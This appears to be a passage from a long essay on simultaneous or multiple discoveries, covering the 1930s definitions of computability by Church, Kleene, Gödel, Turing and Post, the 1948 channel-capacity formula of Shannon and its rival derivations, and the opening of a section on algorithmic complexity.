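Church was trying to build a new foundation for logic, not to define calculation, and his system included a notation for functions. In this notation, λx.(x² + 1) is the function that takes any number x to x² + 1. To apply it to 3, one replaces x with 3. The lambda calculus drops the numbers and arithmetical signs and keeps only variables, the λ and the application of one expression to another. Kleene writes that nobody guessed how much this fragment contained until he and Church began to work on it.

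In January 1932 Kleene started a doctoral thesis on arithmetic in Church's system, and soon needed a formula for the predecessor function, which subtracts one. He found it a few weeks later in a dentist's office. His method starts with the triple (1, 1, 1), and each step drops the first number and adds the successor of the last at the end. The triple becomes (1, 1, 2), then (1, 2, 3), then (2, 3, 4), and after n steps its first entry is the predecessor of n (counting the predecessor of 1 as 1). Church said he had almost convinced himself that no such formula existed. Kleene then tried every calculable function he could think of, and kept finding formulas for them.

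By early 1934 Church had proposed that the lambda-definable functions were exactly the calculable ones. Kleene tried to refute him with a diagonal argument, listing the functions and defining a new one that differs from the nth function at the number n. He realized that no one could carry out the construction by rule, and overnight he became a supporter of the proposal. That spring he and another student, Barkley Rosser, showed that Church's full system was inconsistent, but the lambda calculus survived because it did not depend on the rest of the system.

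Gödel, who had come to Princeton in the autumn of 1933, rejected the proposal. In his lectures of spring 1934 he gave a definition of his own, based on a suggestion that the French logician Jacques Herbrand had sent him in a letter of April 1931. A function is general recursive if there is a finite set of equations from which one can derive exactly one value for each argument, by putting numbers for variables and replacing equals by equals. Addition, for example, needs only two equations:

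add(x, 0) = x, add(x, y + 1) = add(x, y) + 1

Equations of this kind also define Ackermann's function. Gödel did not offer the definition as an account of everything calculable. In a 1965 letter that Kleene quotes, he wrote that in 1934 he had not been at all convinced that it covered every possible recursion.

Church announced his thesis publicly on 19 April 1935, at the American Mathematical Society, stating it in terms of Gödel's recursive functions instead of his own lambda calculus. Sieg (2014), in *Step by Recursive Step*, asks why he had waited more than a year. The full paper, *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (Church, 1936), followed in April 1936. In it he gave both definitions and credited the proof of their equivalence mainly to Kleene. He thought the agreement of two such different definitions, each natural in his view, strengthened the case for the thesis.

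Church's unsolvable problem was to determine whether a lambda formula has a normal form, that is, whether it can be reduced until no substitutions remain. The proof, outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*, shows that a method for solving this problem would let one construct a formula that has a normal form but is missing from a complete list of such formulas. In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, a short paper dated March 1936, Church (1936) concluded from this result that Hilbert's problem has no solution.

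### Turing's machines and Post's worker

Turing started from the human "computer" of 1936, a clerk who calculated for a living, and replaced the clerk with a machine that has a finite number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square determine what it prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. A finite table of these rules describes the machine completely, and Turing coded each table as a number. He also designed a universal machine, which can carry out any other machine's computation when that machine's table is written on its tape.

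Turing's proof that some problems are unsolvable uses machines that print the digits of a number. Call a machine good if it goes on printing digits forever. Suppose some machine D could tell good machines from bad ones by their code numbers. One could then build a machine H that uses D to test the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn. When H finds the kth good machine, it works out the kth digit of that machine's sequence and prints it. H is itself good, because each stage of its work comes to an end. But when H reaches its own code number, the digit it has to work out is the one it is about to print. It starts its own calculation again, reaches the same point, and never prints the digit. H would therefore be both good and not good, so D cannot exist.

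Turing used this to show that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. For each machine he then wrote a first-order formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A general method for recognising provable formulas would therefore tell whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which he had just shown no machine can do.

Turing gave Newman a draft on 15 April 1936. He learned of the Princeton work just as he was ready to submit the paper, which the London Mathematical Society received on 28 May. On 28 August he added an appendix outlining a proof that his definition of computability is equivalent to lambda-definability. Newman wrote to Church, in a letter quoted in Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing, that Turing had worked without supervision or criticism from anyone. Newman hoped a stay in Princeton would keep Turing from becoming a "confirmed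 solitary". Turing went there that autumn and took his doctorate under Church.

In the three-page paper *Finite Combinatory Processes*, Post (1936) imagined a worker in an endless line of boxes, each either empty or marked with a stroke. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, move left or right, and check whether his current box is marked. A numbered list of instructions tells him what to do and which instruction to follow next. Post cited Church and expected his own formulation to be equivalent to recursiveness, but gave no proof. He did not present a universal machine or discuss Hilbert's problem. An editor's note states that he wrote the paper entirely independently of Turing's.

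| | Presented or submitted | Published | What he knew of the others' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 19 April 1935 | March and April 1936 | Gödel's 1931 paper and 1934 lectures |
| Turing | 28 May 1936 | End of 1936 | Gödel's 1931 paper; Church's work only when his own was finished |
| Post | 7 October 1936 | Journal issue dated September 1936 | Gödel's 1931 paper and Church's work |

### Adding one

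A very simple function shows how far apart these frameworks are. In the lambda calculus everything is a function, numbers included. The number 2 is the operation of doing something twice: given f and x, it returns f(f(x)). Adding one to n means doing the thing n times and then once more. With S for the successor function, which adds one,

2 = λf.λx. f(f(x))

S = λn.λf.λx. f(n(f)(x))

To calculate S(2), one puts 2 in place of n, and then uses the fact that 2(f)(x) is f(f(x)):

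S(2) → λf.λx. f(2(f)(x)) → λf.λx. f(f(f(x)))

The last expression does f three times, so it is the number 3.

For a Turing machine, a number can be a row of strokes on the tape. Start the machine in state A on the leftmost stroke and give it this table:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stroke | Move one square right | A |
| A | Blank | Print a stroke | Stop |

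To add one to a number written as two strokes, the machine moves right twice, finds a blank, prints a third stroke and stops. (Turing's own machines of 1936 printed endless sequences of digits. Kleene adapted them to functions in 1941, using similar rows of strokes.) Post's worker would start in the empty box to the left of the strokes, move right until he reached an unmarked box, mark it and stop. In the Herbrand–Gödel system, adding one requires no calculation because it is among the basic symbols.

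Subtracting one shows the difference even more clearly. A Turing machine goes to the end of a row of strokes and erases the last one, and anyone can see that this works. Kleene took weeks to define the same function in the lambda calculus, using an ingenious trick with triples, and Church had nearly concluded that it was impossible.

### What the equivalence proofs leave open

Turing proved that his definition of computability was equivalent to lambda-definability by showing how to simulate each system in the other. He described a machine that works through all the formulas a given lambda formula can be converted into until it finds one that represents an answer. In the other direction, he encoded the whole state of a machine and its tape as a number. The step from one such number to the next is lambda-definable, so a lambda formula can reproduce the machine's whole run. He published the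 details in 1937. Church and Kleene had already shown that lambda-definability was equivalent to recursiveness, so all three definitions describe the same class of functions, and a problem that is unsolvable under one is unsolvable under all.

The Church–Turing thesis says that this class contains everything a person could calculate by rule. The proofs do not establish the thesis, and no one can prove it in the ordinary sense, because calculation by rule is an informal idea. There is good evidence for it, however. Every calculable function that anyone has examined is in the class, and so is every function that known methods produce from members of the class. Later definitions are also equivalent, such as those based on Markov's algorithms and on register machines, which resemble modern computers. But definitions can agree because the people who wrote them share an assumption, and the first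 two came from a few people in Princeton who were talking to one another. The agreement of Turing's definition with those two is stronger evidence, because he had worked apart from the Princeton group.

Church also argued directly that a calculation goes step by step, and if each step is recursive, so is the whole. The conclusion follows, but Soare calls the premise the fatal weakness of the argument, since Church gave no reason why every elementary step of every possible calculation must be recursive. Church saw the difficulty and replied that without some such assumption, one could hardly give the notion of a system of logic any exact meaning.

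### Why Gödel held out

Gödel told Church in 1934 that the proposal to identify calculability with lambda-definability was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". According to Church's letter to Kleene of November 1935, Church replied that if Gödel proposed any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that lambda-definability included it. Martin Davis's "Why Gödel Didn't Have Church's Thesis" (1982) quotes another part of the letter, in which Gödel suggests stating the generally accepted properties of calculability as axioms and seeing what follows. Gödel wanted an argument from the meaning of calculability, but Church's evidence was that every calculable function tried so far had turned out to be lambda-definable. Gödel still did not accept the thesis when Church published it, even though it used his own recursive functions.

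Turing supplied an argument of the kind Gödel wanted, in the ninth section of his paper. He asked what a clerk can actually do while calculating, and derived the restrictions on the machine from the clerk's limits:

- The clerk can use only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart.
- He can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Turing's illustration is that nobody can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
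- He can shift his attention only a limited distance at a time, since he must recognise each new square at once.
- He has finitely many relevant states of mind, because with infinitely many some would be so close that he would confuse them.

The last point is the most open to doubt, and Turing gave a second version that avoids it. The clerk can always break off, leave a note on how to continue, and come back later. If he does this after every step, the note replaces the state of mind, and the note is only symbols on paper. A Turing machine can calculate anything such a clerk can.

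Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, argued in "The Confluence of Ideas in 1936" (1988) that Turing's analysis does more than support the thesis. Soare quotes him as saying that "it proves a theorem". Following Gandy and Sieg, Soare takes the theorem to be that a machine can do anything the idealised clerk can do, and the remaining thesis to be the much more modest claim that a mechanical procedure is one that such a clerk could carry out. The analysis also repairs Church's argument, because it explains why the elementary steps must be simple. Turing himself claimed less, writing that any argument on the question must in the end appeal to intuition.

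Gödel accepted the analysis and never changed his mind. In a letter of 1968 he wrote that only Turing's paper had completely convinced him. Gandy was Turing's friend as well as his student, and Soare was campaigning to rename recursion theory after computability, so one might discount their enthusiasm a little. It is harder to discount Church and Kleene, whose own definitions competed with Turing's. Church wrote in his 1937 review that Turing's version made the identification with the ordinary idea of calculability immediately evident, and Kleene called it compelling. Their testimony, together with Gödel's, is the strongest evidence that Turing did something the others had not.

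Kleene, however, had believed the thesis since the day he failed to refute it, well before he had heard of Turing. Davis told Kleene in 1979 that he thought Gödel had been won over partly by the equivalence results and Kleene's normal form theorem, which shows that every general recursive function can be obtained from primitive recursive ones with a single search for the least number that meets some condition. So the convergence of the definitions may have helped persuade Gödel, though he credited Turing alone.

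### Post in 1921

Post had worked on these questions before any of the others. In 1920 and 1921 he held a fellowship at Princeton and looked for a decision method for *Principia Mathematica*, the system in which Whitehead and Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. He reduced its rules to simple operations that remove certain letters from the front of a string and add others at the end. Even for some tiny systems of this kind, he couldn't predict whether the strings would die out, repeat or grow for ever. He came to suspect that no method existed, and used a diagonal argument to conclude that the general problem was unsolvable. He also saw that this meant no consistent system of logic could be complete. These conclusions contained much of the substance of what Gödel published in 1931 and Church in 1936.

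Post published none of it at the time. His argument assumed that his string operations could generate anything that any set of rules can, and he thought he first had to analyse all the ways the human mind can carry out a finite process. Mental illness also interrupted his work for long periods, and he was slow to publish in any case. Urquhart (2008) describes a paper on generalised differentiation: Post did much of the work as an undergraduate before 1917, but first presented it in 1923 and published it in full only later. In 1941 he wrote an account of his work on string operations, "Absolutely Unsolvable Problems and Relatively Undecidable Propositions". A journal rejected the full account, and it appeared only in 1965, in a collection that Davis edited.

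Post's reservation was much like Gödel's objection to Church, and he still held it in 1936. He complained that calling the thesis a definition, as Church did, hides a discovery about the limits of human mathematical powers and "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He preferred to call it a working hypothesis, which further testing might raise to a natural law. De Mol (2013) took the title *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens* from his phrase for the subject. Post planned to devise wider and wider formulations and show that each reduced to the first. He wanted his worker to be psychologically realistic, but unlike Turing, he did not use the worker's limits to justify the form of the rules.

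Mendel's readers did little with his paper, but Post's results had no effect on logicians in the 1920s because he kept them in his notebooks. They are still good evidence that Gödel's theorem, which would otherwise look like a singleton, was a forestalled multiple, since Post already had most of the argument when Gödel published. Calling a discovery a forestalled multiple requires evidence like Post's later account, which he wrote from memory twenty years afterwards but based on notes he had made at the time.

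### The three tests

The definitions of 1936 came very close together. Church made his private proposal to Gödel little more than two years before Turing's draft, and his public announcement in April 1935, about a year before the draft.

Computability had fewer independent discoverers than definitions. Lambda-definability and general recursiveness count as one discovery because they came out of one circle, in which Kleene worked on both and Gödel's objections influenced what Church published. Turing made a second discovery independently, although he and Church both started from Gödel's 1931 paper. The citation study that classed Church as Turing's source is wrong. Post's 1936 paper was independent of Turing but not of Church. His 1921 work was independent of everyone, which makes him a third discoverer of unsolvability, though not of the finished theory.

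Sameness is usually the hardest test to apply, but here mathematicians could prove that the discoveries defined the same class of functions, and Church and Turing gave the same answer to Hilbert. But their frameworks differed. *Displacing Science* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2024) describes the Turing machine and the lambda calculus as fundamentally different concepts serving the same purpose, and the two ways of adding one support this. Post's boxes are very close to Turing's tape, but only Turing had the universal machine and the analysis of the clerk. Charles Babbage's work shows how little the result can mean without a framework. He designed a programmable calculating engine in the 1830s, and Gandy pointed out that its operations, taken in the abstract, are enough to compute exactly the Turing-computable functions. However, Babbage had no problem that required anyone to define that class.

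How much difference Turing made therefore depends on which discovery one means. The answer to Hilbert's problem did not arrive any sooner because of him, since Church had already published it. No one else produced the analysis that convinced Gödel, so there is no gap between two discoveries that could put an upper limit on how much Turing's work mattered. Without Turing, Post would have been the most likely person to supply that analysis, as he had known since 1921 that something like it was missing.

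## Information and channel capacity, 1948

In 1948 at least eight people had worked out much the same formula for how fast a noisy channel can carry information. Only one of them, the mathematician Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, also built a general theory of communication. His version of the formula is

C = W log2(1 + P/N)

where W is the width of the channel's frequency band in hertz, P the average power of the signal and N the average power of the noise. C is the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which anyone can send information through it reliably. The unit is bits per second, and one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. People who disagree about whether Shannon's discovery was a multiple often turn out to be talking about different things, some about the formula and some about the theory.

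### What the general theory contains

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set aside the meaning of messages and treated each one as a selection from a set of possible messages. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …)

Entropy measures the average information per symbol, in bits. Shannon's example is a source that produces the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. A fixed-length code would use two binary digits per letter, but the code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 gives the more common letters shorter codes and averages exactly 1.75. His source coding theorem generalises this result. No code can average fewer binary digits per symbol than the entropy, and codes for long blocks of symbols can come arbitrarily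 close to it.

Shannon then added noise. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and noise flips one digit in a hundred at random. The receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong, and identifying them would take 0.081 bits for each digit sent, or 81 bits a second. The channel therefore transmits information at 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 that subtracting the ten wrong digits would give. In general, a channel's capacity is the largest difference, over all possible sources, between the source's entropy and the uncertainty that remains once the signal has arrived.

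By the central theorem, a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, but no code can do so above capacity. Shannon remarked that one would expect otherwise. The obvious way to reduce errors is to repeat each digit, which slows transmission. Sending each digit three times and taking the majority cuts the errors on this channel from one in a hundred to about three in ten thousand, but it also cuts the rate to 333 digits a second. More repetition pushes the rate towards zero. According to the theorem, the same channel can carry 900 bits a second with fewer errors than any given number of repetitions would leave.

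Shannon's proof shows that good codes exist without constructing one:

1. Over a long time T, the source that makes best use of the channel has about 2^(TH) likely signals, where H is its entropy per second. Any received signal could plausibly have come from about 2^(TE) of them, where E is the uncertainty per second that noise leaves behind. The capacity C is H − E.
2. To send information at a rate R below C, pick 2^(TR) of the likely signals at random and let each stand for one message.
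3. The receiver goes wrong only if a second chosen signal happens to be among the plausible causes of what he received. The chance of that is about 2^(TR) × 2^(TE) / 2^(TH), which equals 2^(−T(C − R)) and shrinks towards zero as T grows.
4. If codes picked at random make few errors on average, at least one code makes few errors.

The formula for capacity in terms of W, P and N comes near the end of the paper, as an application. For the random thermal noise of electrical circuits, capacity is the greatest possible entropy of the received signal minus the entropy of the noise. When signal power is limited, this difference is W log2((P + N)/N).

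### The other derivations

*Laplume, sous le masque* (Flandrin and Rioul, 2016) lists seven other people who proposed a very similar formula in 1948. Several had a connection to the 12 November 1947 symposium of the New York section of the Institute of Radio Engineers, where Shannon presented his first results.

| | Date | Known contact with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Jacques Laplume | April 1948 | None known |
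| Stanford Goldman | May 1948 | First learned the formula from Tuller |
| William Tuller | Thesis June 1948, article May 1949 | Attended the symposium |
| C. W. Earp | June 1948 | Cited the symposium |
| Claude Shannon | July and October 1948 | Spoke at the symposium |
| André Clavier | December 1948 | Spoke at the symposium |
| Norbert Wiener | 1948, in his book *Cybernetics* | Mentioned Shannon's work in the book |
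| Herbert Sullivan | Unpublished | Attended the symposium |

Shannon's formula appeared in the October instalment of his paper, after Laplume, Goldman and Earp had published. But he had given his talk to an audience of radio engineers before any of them published. In the discussion afterwards, Harold Wheeler asked whether the 1 inside the logarithm was necessary.

Some of the others had evidence of earlier work. Earp claimed in a footnote that he had written the original form of his paper in October 1946. In *Theoretical Limitations on the Rate of Transmission of Information*, Tuller (1949) wrote that he learned of Shannon's work in the spring of 1946, when he had just finished the basic work for his own, but did not know the details until the summer of 1948, about eight months after completing his. That means he finished close to the date of the symposium, where a report in the magazine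 *Electronics* places him in the audience. Perhaps the talk gave few details, or perhaps Tuller misremembered in his own favor. Shannon, who had the most to lose, accepted that Wiener, Tuller and Sullivan had developed their formulas independently.

### Laplume's count

Jacques Laplume is the best candidate for a discoverer who owed Shannon nothing. He was a 27-year-old radio engineer at the Thomson-Houston company in Paris. On 26 April 1948 the French Academy of Sciences heard his note on the number of signals that a receiver can tell apart in the presence of "erratic" noise. It runs to less than two pages and cites nobody. Flandrin and Rioul reconstruct his reasoning, which turns the problem into one of stacking blocks:

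1. Draw a chart with frequency along the bottom and power up the side. A signal that lasts T seconds cannot show differences in frequency finer than 1/T, so a band of width B divides into n = BT columns.
2. Noise blurs the power in each column. Divide the columns into cells as high as the noise level, since the receiver cannot see anything smaller.
3. A signal of power P then has N cells to spend, where N/n equals P/b, the ratio of signal power to noise power in the band.
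4. Two signals are distinguishable if they stack their cells differently. The number of ways to place up to N cells in n columns is M = (N + n)! / (N! n!). With three cells and two columns, for example, there are ten.
5. When N and n are large, a standard approximation for factorials gives log M ≈ N log(1 + n/N) + n log(1 + N/n).
6. If the signal is much stronger than the noise, N is much larger than n. Laplume then dropped the first term. Dividing what remains by T gives a rate of B log(1 + P/b), which is Shannon's formula in different letters.

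Laplume's argument is ingenious, but its exact agreement with Shannon's formula is partly luck. The term he dropped shrinks only slowly relative to the one he kept as the power ratio rises, and at a ratio of 1,000 it is still about a seventh as large. With both terms, his estimate for a 3,000-hertz band at that ratio would have been about 34,200 bits a second, while Shannon's formula gives 29,900. At a power ratio of 1 the two terms are equal, and the full count is twice Shannon's figure.

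Laplume's note of 1948 also leaves out the 1 inside the logarithm, which makes little difference for strong signals but gives a capacity of zero when signal and noise are equally powerful. He included the 1 in a longer version published in 1950, but by then he had read about Tuller's and Shannon's results in a French article. He independently found only the formula for strong signals and the practical lesson that one can trade bandwidth for power, or in his words "kilocycles" for "decibels".

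Laplume probably worked in isolation, but this is not certain. His cells resemble those in a 1946 paper by Dennis Gabor, who worked for Thomson-Houston's British sister company, although Gabor's chart plotted frequency against time and his theory did not include noise. Flandrin and Rioul also note that Laplume wrote W for bandwidth in 1948, as English speakers did, but used the French B in 1950, and they wonder whether this reflects some American influence. The change of symbol is weak evidence, and nothing else suggests that he had heard of the New York meeting. Nobody seems to have cited the note until historians found it in the late 1990s. Laplume soon moved on to semiconductors and later helped prepare France's first nuclear test.

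### Counting amplitudes

Most of the others reasoned as Tuller did. A band of width W can carry 2W independent amplitude values a second. Tuller assumed that a receiver recognises a change in amplitude as large as the noise and misses anything smaller. If the signal's amplitude is S and the noise's is N, the receiver can tell apart 1 + S/N levels, and the channel carries

2W log2(1 + S/N) bits per second.

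This looks like Shannon's formula multiplied by two, but S/N is a ratio of amplitudes, and power varies as the square of amplitude. For a telephone-like band of 3,000 hertz, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Power ratio | Amplitude ratio | Tuller, bits per second | Shannon, bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 30,200 | 29,900 |
| 1 | 1 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 825 | 43 |

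For a strong signal, an engineer would never notice the difference between Tuller's rate and the true limit, which no code can exceed. When signal and noise are equal, Tuller's rate is double the limit, and when the signal is a hundred times weaker than the noise, it is about nineteen times the limit.

Shannon's rough count of levels in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, a more accessible paper of 1949, shows where Tuller's error comes in. The powers of independent signals and noise add, so the received signal has power P + N and an amplitude √((P + N)/N) times that of the noise. Tuller had in effect added the amplitudes instead. When signal and noise are equal, Shannon's count gives 1.41 levels and Tuller's gives 2.

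Rioul and Magossi (2014) showed in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule* that the amplitude method, which counts signal levels, agrees exactly with Shannon's formula if the noise has a hard limit and every value within that limit is equally likely. For example, a signal might have four levels, at −3, −1, 1 and 3 volts, with noise equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1 volt. The receiver can always identify the level, so each value carries log2 4 = 2 bits. The average signal power is 5 and the noise power is one third, a ratio of 15, so Shannon's formula also gives ½ log2(1 + 15) = 2 bits per value. Tuller's mistake was to apply the count to average amplitudes. His result would have been correct for this kind of noise if he had used maximum amplitudes.

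### Wiener's claim

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, came closest to Shannon. In *Cybernetics* he asked how much information about an unknown quantity X an observer gains from Y, the sum of X and random noise. If signal and noise are both Gaussian, the answer is ½ log2(1 + P/N) bits, which is Shannon's formula for a single value. Wiener used a logarithmic, probabilistic measure of information equivalent to Shannon's entropy, drawing on a suggestion from John von Neumann. He did not derive the measure from a problem about sending messages.

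Wiener wrote that the idea had occurred at about the same time to the statistician R. A. Fisher, to Shannon and to himself. In 1956 he went further, describing the theory of information by bits as the work of "C. E. Shannon and myself". Rioul and Magossi quote a scornful remark by John Pierce, Shannon's colleague at Bell Laboratories, that Wiener wrongly thought he already knew what Shannon had done and "never actually found out". Pierce was not a neutral source, and he was repeating what others had told him.

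People closer to the events were kinder. Robert Fano, an engineer at MIT, where Wiener also worked, might have favoured him but credited both men. Fano (1949), in *The Transmission of Information*, wrote that Wiener had taken the first and most significant step while working on aiming anti-aircraft guns, when he realised that every communication problem is statistical. A signal that the receiver could predict with certainty would give him no information. Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, report Shannon's view that the field owed Wiener a great debt for much of its basic philosophy. They also report that Wiener acknowledged that Shannon's early work on switching circuits and logic predated his own interest in the subject.

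Wiener therefore has a good claim to the statistical view of communication, the measure of information and the formula, but not to the theorem about rare errors. His calculation gives the average amount an observer learns from a noisy reading. It does not show that a sender can choose signals so that the observer almost never makes a mistake, and *Cybernetics* contains no codes for making such a choice.

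Fano reached some of the general theory by another route, finding a way to build efficient codes for transmission without noise. His method is to divide the possible messages into two groups as nearly equal in total probability as possible, give the first group the digit 0 and the second the digit 1, and repeat the division within each group. For Shannon's four letters, the first division separates A from the rest, the second separates B from C and D, and the resulting code is the same as Shannon's. Shannon described the method as substantially the same as his own and credited Fano with finding it independently. Fano, however, said that Wiener and Shannon had already published most of the results in his paper, and he took the word "bit" from Shannon. Source coding is therefore at least partly a multiple discovery, although Fano finished his report in March 1949 with Shannon's paper available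 to him.

### Had the time come?

Rioul and Magossi quote conflicting views. The engineer Lars Lundheim calls the formula "a scientific concept whose time had come". The information theorist Sergio Verdú says that by 1948 various researchers had recognised the need for a theory relating transmission rate, reliability, bandwidth and noise. Robert McEliece wrote in his textbook that, in hindsight, the times were ripe for many great discoveries, but added, "Not so with information theory." He thought Shannon's results were so original that even specialists could not grasp their significance.

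Lundheim and Verdú are clearly right about the formula. In 1928 Ralph Hartley of Bell Laboratories measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages, and showed that the amount of information a system can carry grows with its bandwidth. He took the number of distinguishable signal levels as given, and Rioul and Magossi find no mention of noise limits in his paper. Textbooks still often credit him with the rule that noise determines the number of levels, which would put the discovery twenty years before Shannon. Rioul and Magossi trace this attribution to a 1951 article and a 1965 textbook.

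Two inventions of the 1930s then brought noise to engineers' attention. Edwin Armstrong showed that frequency modulation could overcome noise by using a wider band. Alec Reeves invented pulse-code modulation, which measures a sound wave at regular intervals, rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of levels and transmits the level as digits. Anyone designing such a system has to work out how many levels can be told apart despite the noise, and that calculation leads most of the way to Tuller's formula. Shannon opens his paper by saying that such modulation methods had intensified interest in a general theory of communication.

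McEliece was talking about the theory, where he has a much better case. Lundheim also considers the general theory to have been ahead of its time. Tuller assumed that a receiver instantly recognises a change in amplitude equal to the noise, which is far from true with thermal noise. If the levels are one average noise amplitude apart, the noise will push a typical value closer to a wrong level about 60 per cent of the time. Because Tuller assumed this problem away, he had no reason to ask how rare a code could make errors, or what that would require. Shannon's theorem answers that question, which most of the other derivations did not address.

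### The transistor and Hamming's codes

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who advises his colleagues to study singletons, gives Shannon as a leading example. The closest earlier work he knows of is by Harry Nyquist, another Bell engineer, in the 1920s, and he believes nobody came much closer in the next twenty years. Wentworth considers the central idea to be that channel capacity is fungible, like money. Shannon showed that every source has an entropy and every channel a capacity, both measured in bits, and that with suitable coding any source can be sent over any channel with enough capacity. Before this, it was natural to think that each kind of message needed its own kind of line, because telephone engineers had to amplify a continuously varying voltage without distorting it, while a telegraph relay only had to distinguish high voltage from low.

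Wentworth's claim that nobody came closer is too strong, given Hartley's measure of information, the formulas of 1948 and Wiener's use of entropy. The claim is better supported for the fungibility of channels, which depends on the coding theorems.

Wentworth also compares Shannon's theory with the transistor, which came out of the same laboratory in the same years. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made one kind, and William Shockley soon devised another. The group worried throughout that outsiders would beat them to a patent, and physicists at Purdue University were close enough to justify the worry. Wentworth finds no such fear of rivals in Shannon's case, which he takes as some evidence that Shannon had none.

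This reverses Merton's argument from scientists' behaviour, and the reversed argument is weaker. A scientist who fears rivals must know of some, but he may be unafraid only because he isn't looking for them. Shannon worked largely alone. Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented* describes his friend Barney Oliver as one of the few people who heard the ideas before they were published. Shannon did have rivals for the formula, but he learned of their work late. A laboratory also has a commercial reason to worry about competitors for a patent, but not for a theorem.

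Wentworth's explanation of the difference is more persuasive than the comparison itself. Everyone could see that an amplifier smaller and more reliable than a vacuum tube would be valuable, so several groups tried to make one. With information, it was not obvious that there was a problem to solve. When one of his critics suggested that Shannon was simply among the first hundred people to meet the problem, Wentworth replied that so few had met it because it was so hard to see. The two nearly agreed that the crux is whether one could have stated the problem to any competent engineer. One could have stated the problem of trading bandwidth against noise, and several engineers solved it. It is just as easy to ask whether errors can be made arbitrarily rare without the transmission rate falling to zero, but the question would have seemed pointless to anyone who thought the answer was obviously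 no.

Wentworth's strongest evidence of Shannon's influence is error-correcting codes. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, published the first efficient one in 1950. It adds three check digits to every four message digits. Each check digit makes the number of 1s in a particular group of digits even. When the receiver repeats the three checks, there are eight possible patterns of passes and failures, one for each of the seven digits that might be wrong and one for no error. Wentworth calls it a smoking gun that people had been sending messages over noisy lines for a century with nothing nearly as good, and that the breakthrough then came from Shannon's officemate.

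His critic replied that such codes were of little use before digital computers, which were still new, and that any of the thousands of engineers working on computers might have found one by listing the sixteen possible four-digit messages and the errors that could occur in them. The gain was also modest. Hamming's code uses seven digits to send four and correct any single error, while sending the four digits twice, with a check digit on each copy, does the same with ten. Wentworth answered that the code can be worked by hand, and that operators of the early transatlantic telegraph would have been glad of it because they often had to send a message several times over a slow and noisy cable. He added that nobody else is known to have found such a code in the years around Hamming's discovery.

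The telegraph is a good reply to the point about computers. But sharing an office with Shannon doesn't show that Hamming needed his theory. Hamming's construction uses parity and counting, not entropy or capacity. The publication dates also obscure the order of events. Shannon's 1948 paper already includes a seven-digit code and credits the method to Hamming, so the code existed before the theory was in print, although Hamming may well have heard the theory in conversation.

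A better measure of Shannon's contribution is the gap between Hamming's code and the theoretical limit. On the channel that flips one digit in a hundred, Hamming's code delivers 571 message digits a second and still gets about one block in five hundred wrong. Shannon's theorem shows that up to 919 bits a second can be sent with errors as rare as one likes. An engineer with only Hamming's code could not have known that so much improvement was possible. Wentworth himself suggests that Shannon's main effect on coding was to give designers a target. They spent the following decades trying to reach it.

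### How many discoveries?

The formulas count as the same discovery, with some reservations. Wiener's calculation matches Shannon's exactly. Laplume's and Tuller's agree closely with it for strong signals, the range that engineers of the time cared about most, but fail for weak ones. The results were clearly close in time. Shannon spoke in November 1947, Laplume's note followed five months later, and Tuller and Earp dated their own first versions to 1946. Shannon later explained that the July 1940 date printed on one of his manuscripts, which would have given him a long lead, was a typographical error.

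Several names drop off the list if only independent discoverers count. Goldman got the formula from Tuller. Tuller, Earp, Clavier and Sullivan all had some link to the symposium, though most of them had probably done their work before it. Wiener and Laplume are the clearest independent discoverers. Even if only these two are counted alongside Shannon, the formula was a multiple discovery, and he can have hastened it by a year or so at most.

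Only parts of the general theory had more than one discoverer. Wiener also had its measure of information, and Fano reached its source coding by his own route, with some help from what Shannon had published. The theorem that errors can be made as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity has no second discoverer. It may still have been a forestalled multiple, since Wiener and Fano were at the same institute, both had the measure of information, and Shannon's proof was in print by the summer of 1948. But none of the seven other derivations contains even a partial version of the theorem, whereas Post's notes from 1921 show how near he had come to Gödel's.

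## Algorithmic complexity, 1960 to 1969

Shannon's entropy measures the average information a source produces, so it cannot measure the information in a single message whose source has no known probabilities. In the 1960s, three people independently found a way to do this by relating an object's complexity to the size of the programs that produce it. They were Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence; Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the Soviet Union's most eminent mathematicians; and Gregory Chaitin, an undergraduate at City College in New York, where Post had taught.

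### The shortest program

Suppose that objects and programs are both strings of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops.

A program can print the thousand-digit string that repeats 01 five hundred times using little more than the instruction to print 01 and the number 500, which takes nine bits. A million digits of the same pattern need only about ten bits more, because 500,000 takes nineteen. For a string of a thousand coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the shortest program almost always has to contain more or less the whole string, along with an instruction to print it.

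A counting argument proves that most strings cannot be shortened much. There are 2^1000 strings of a thousand binary digits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. The definition also distinguishes two strings that probability theory treats alike, since a fair coin is as likely to produce the repeating string as any other particular string of a thousand digits.

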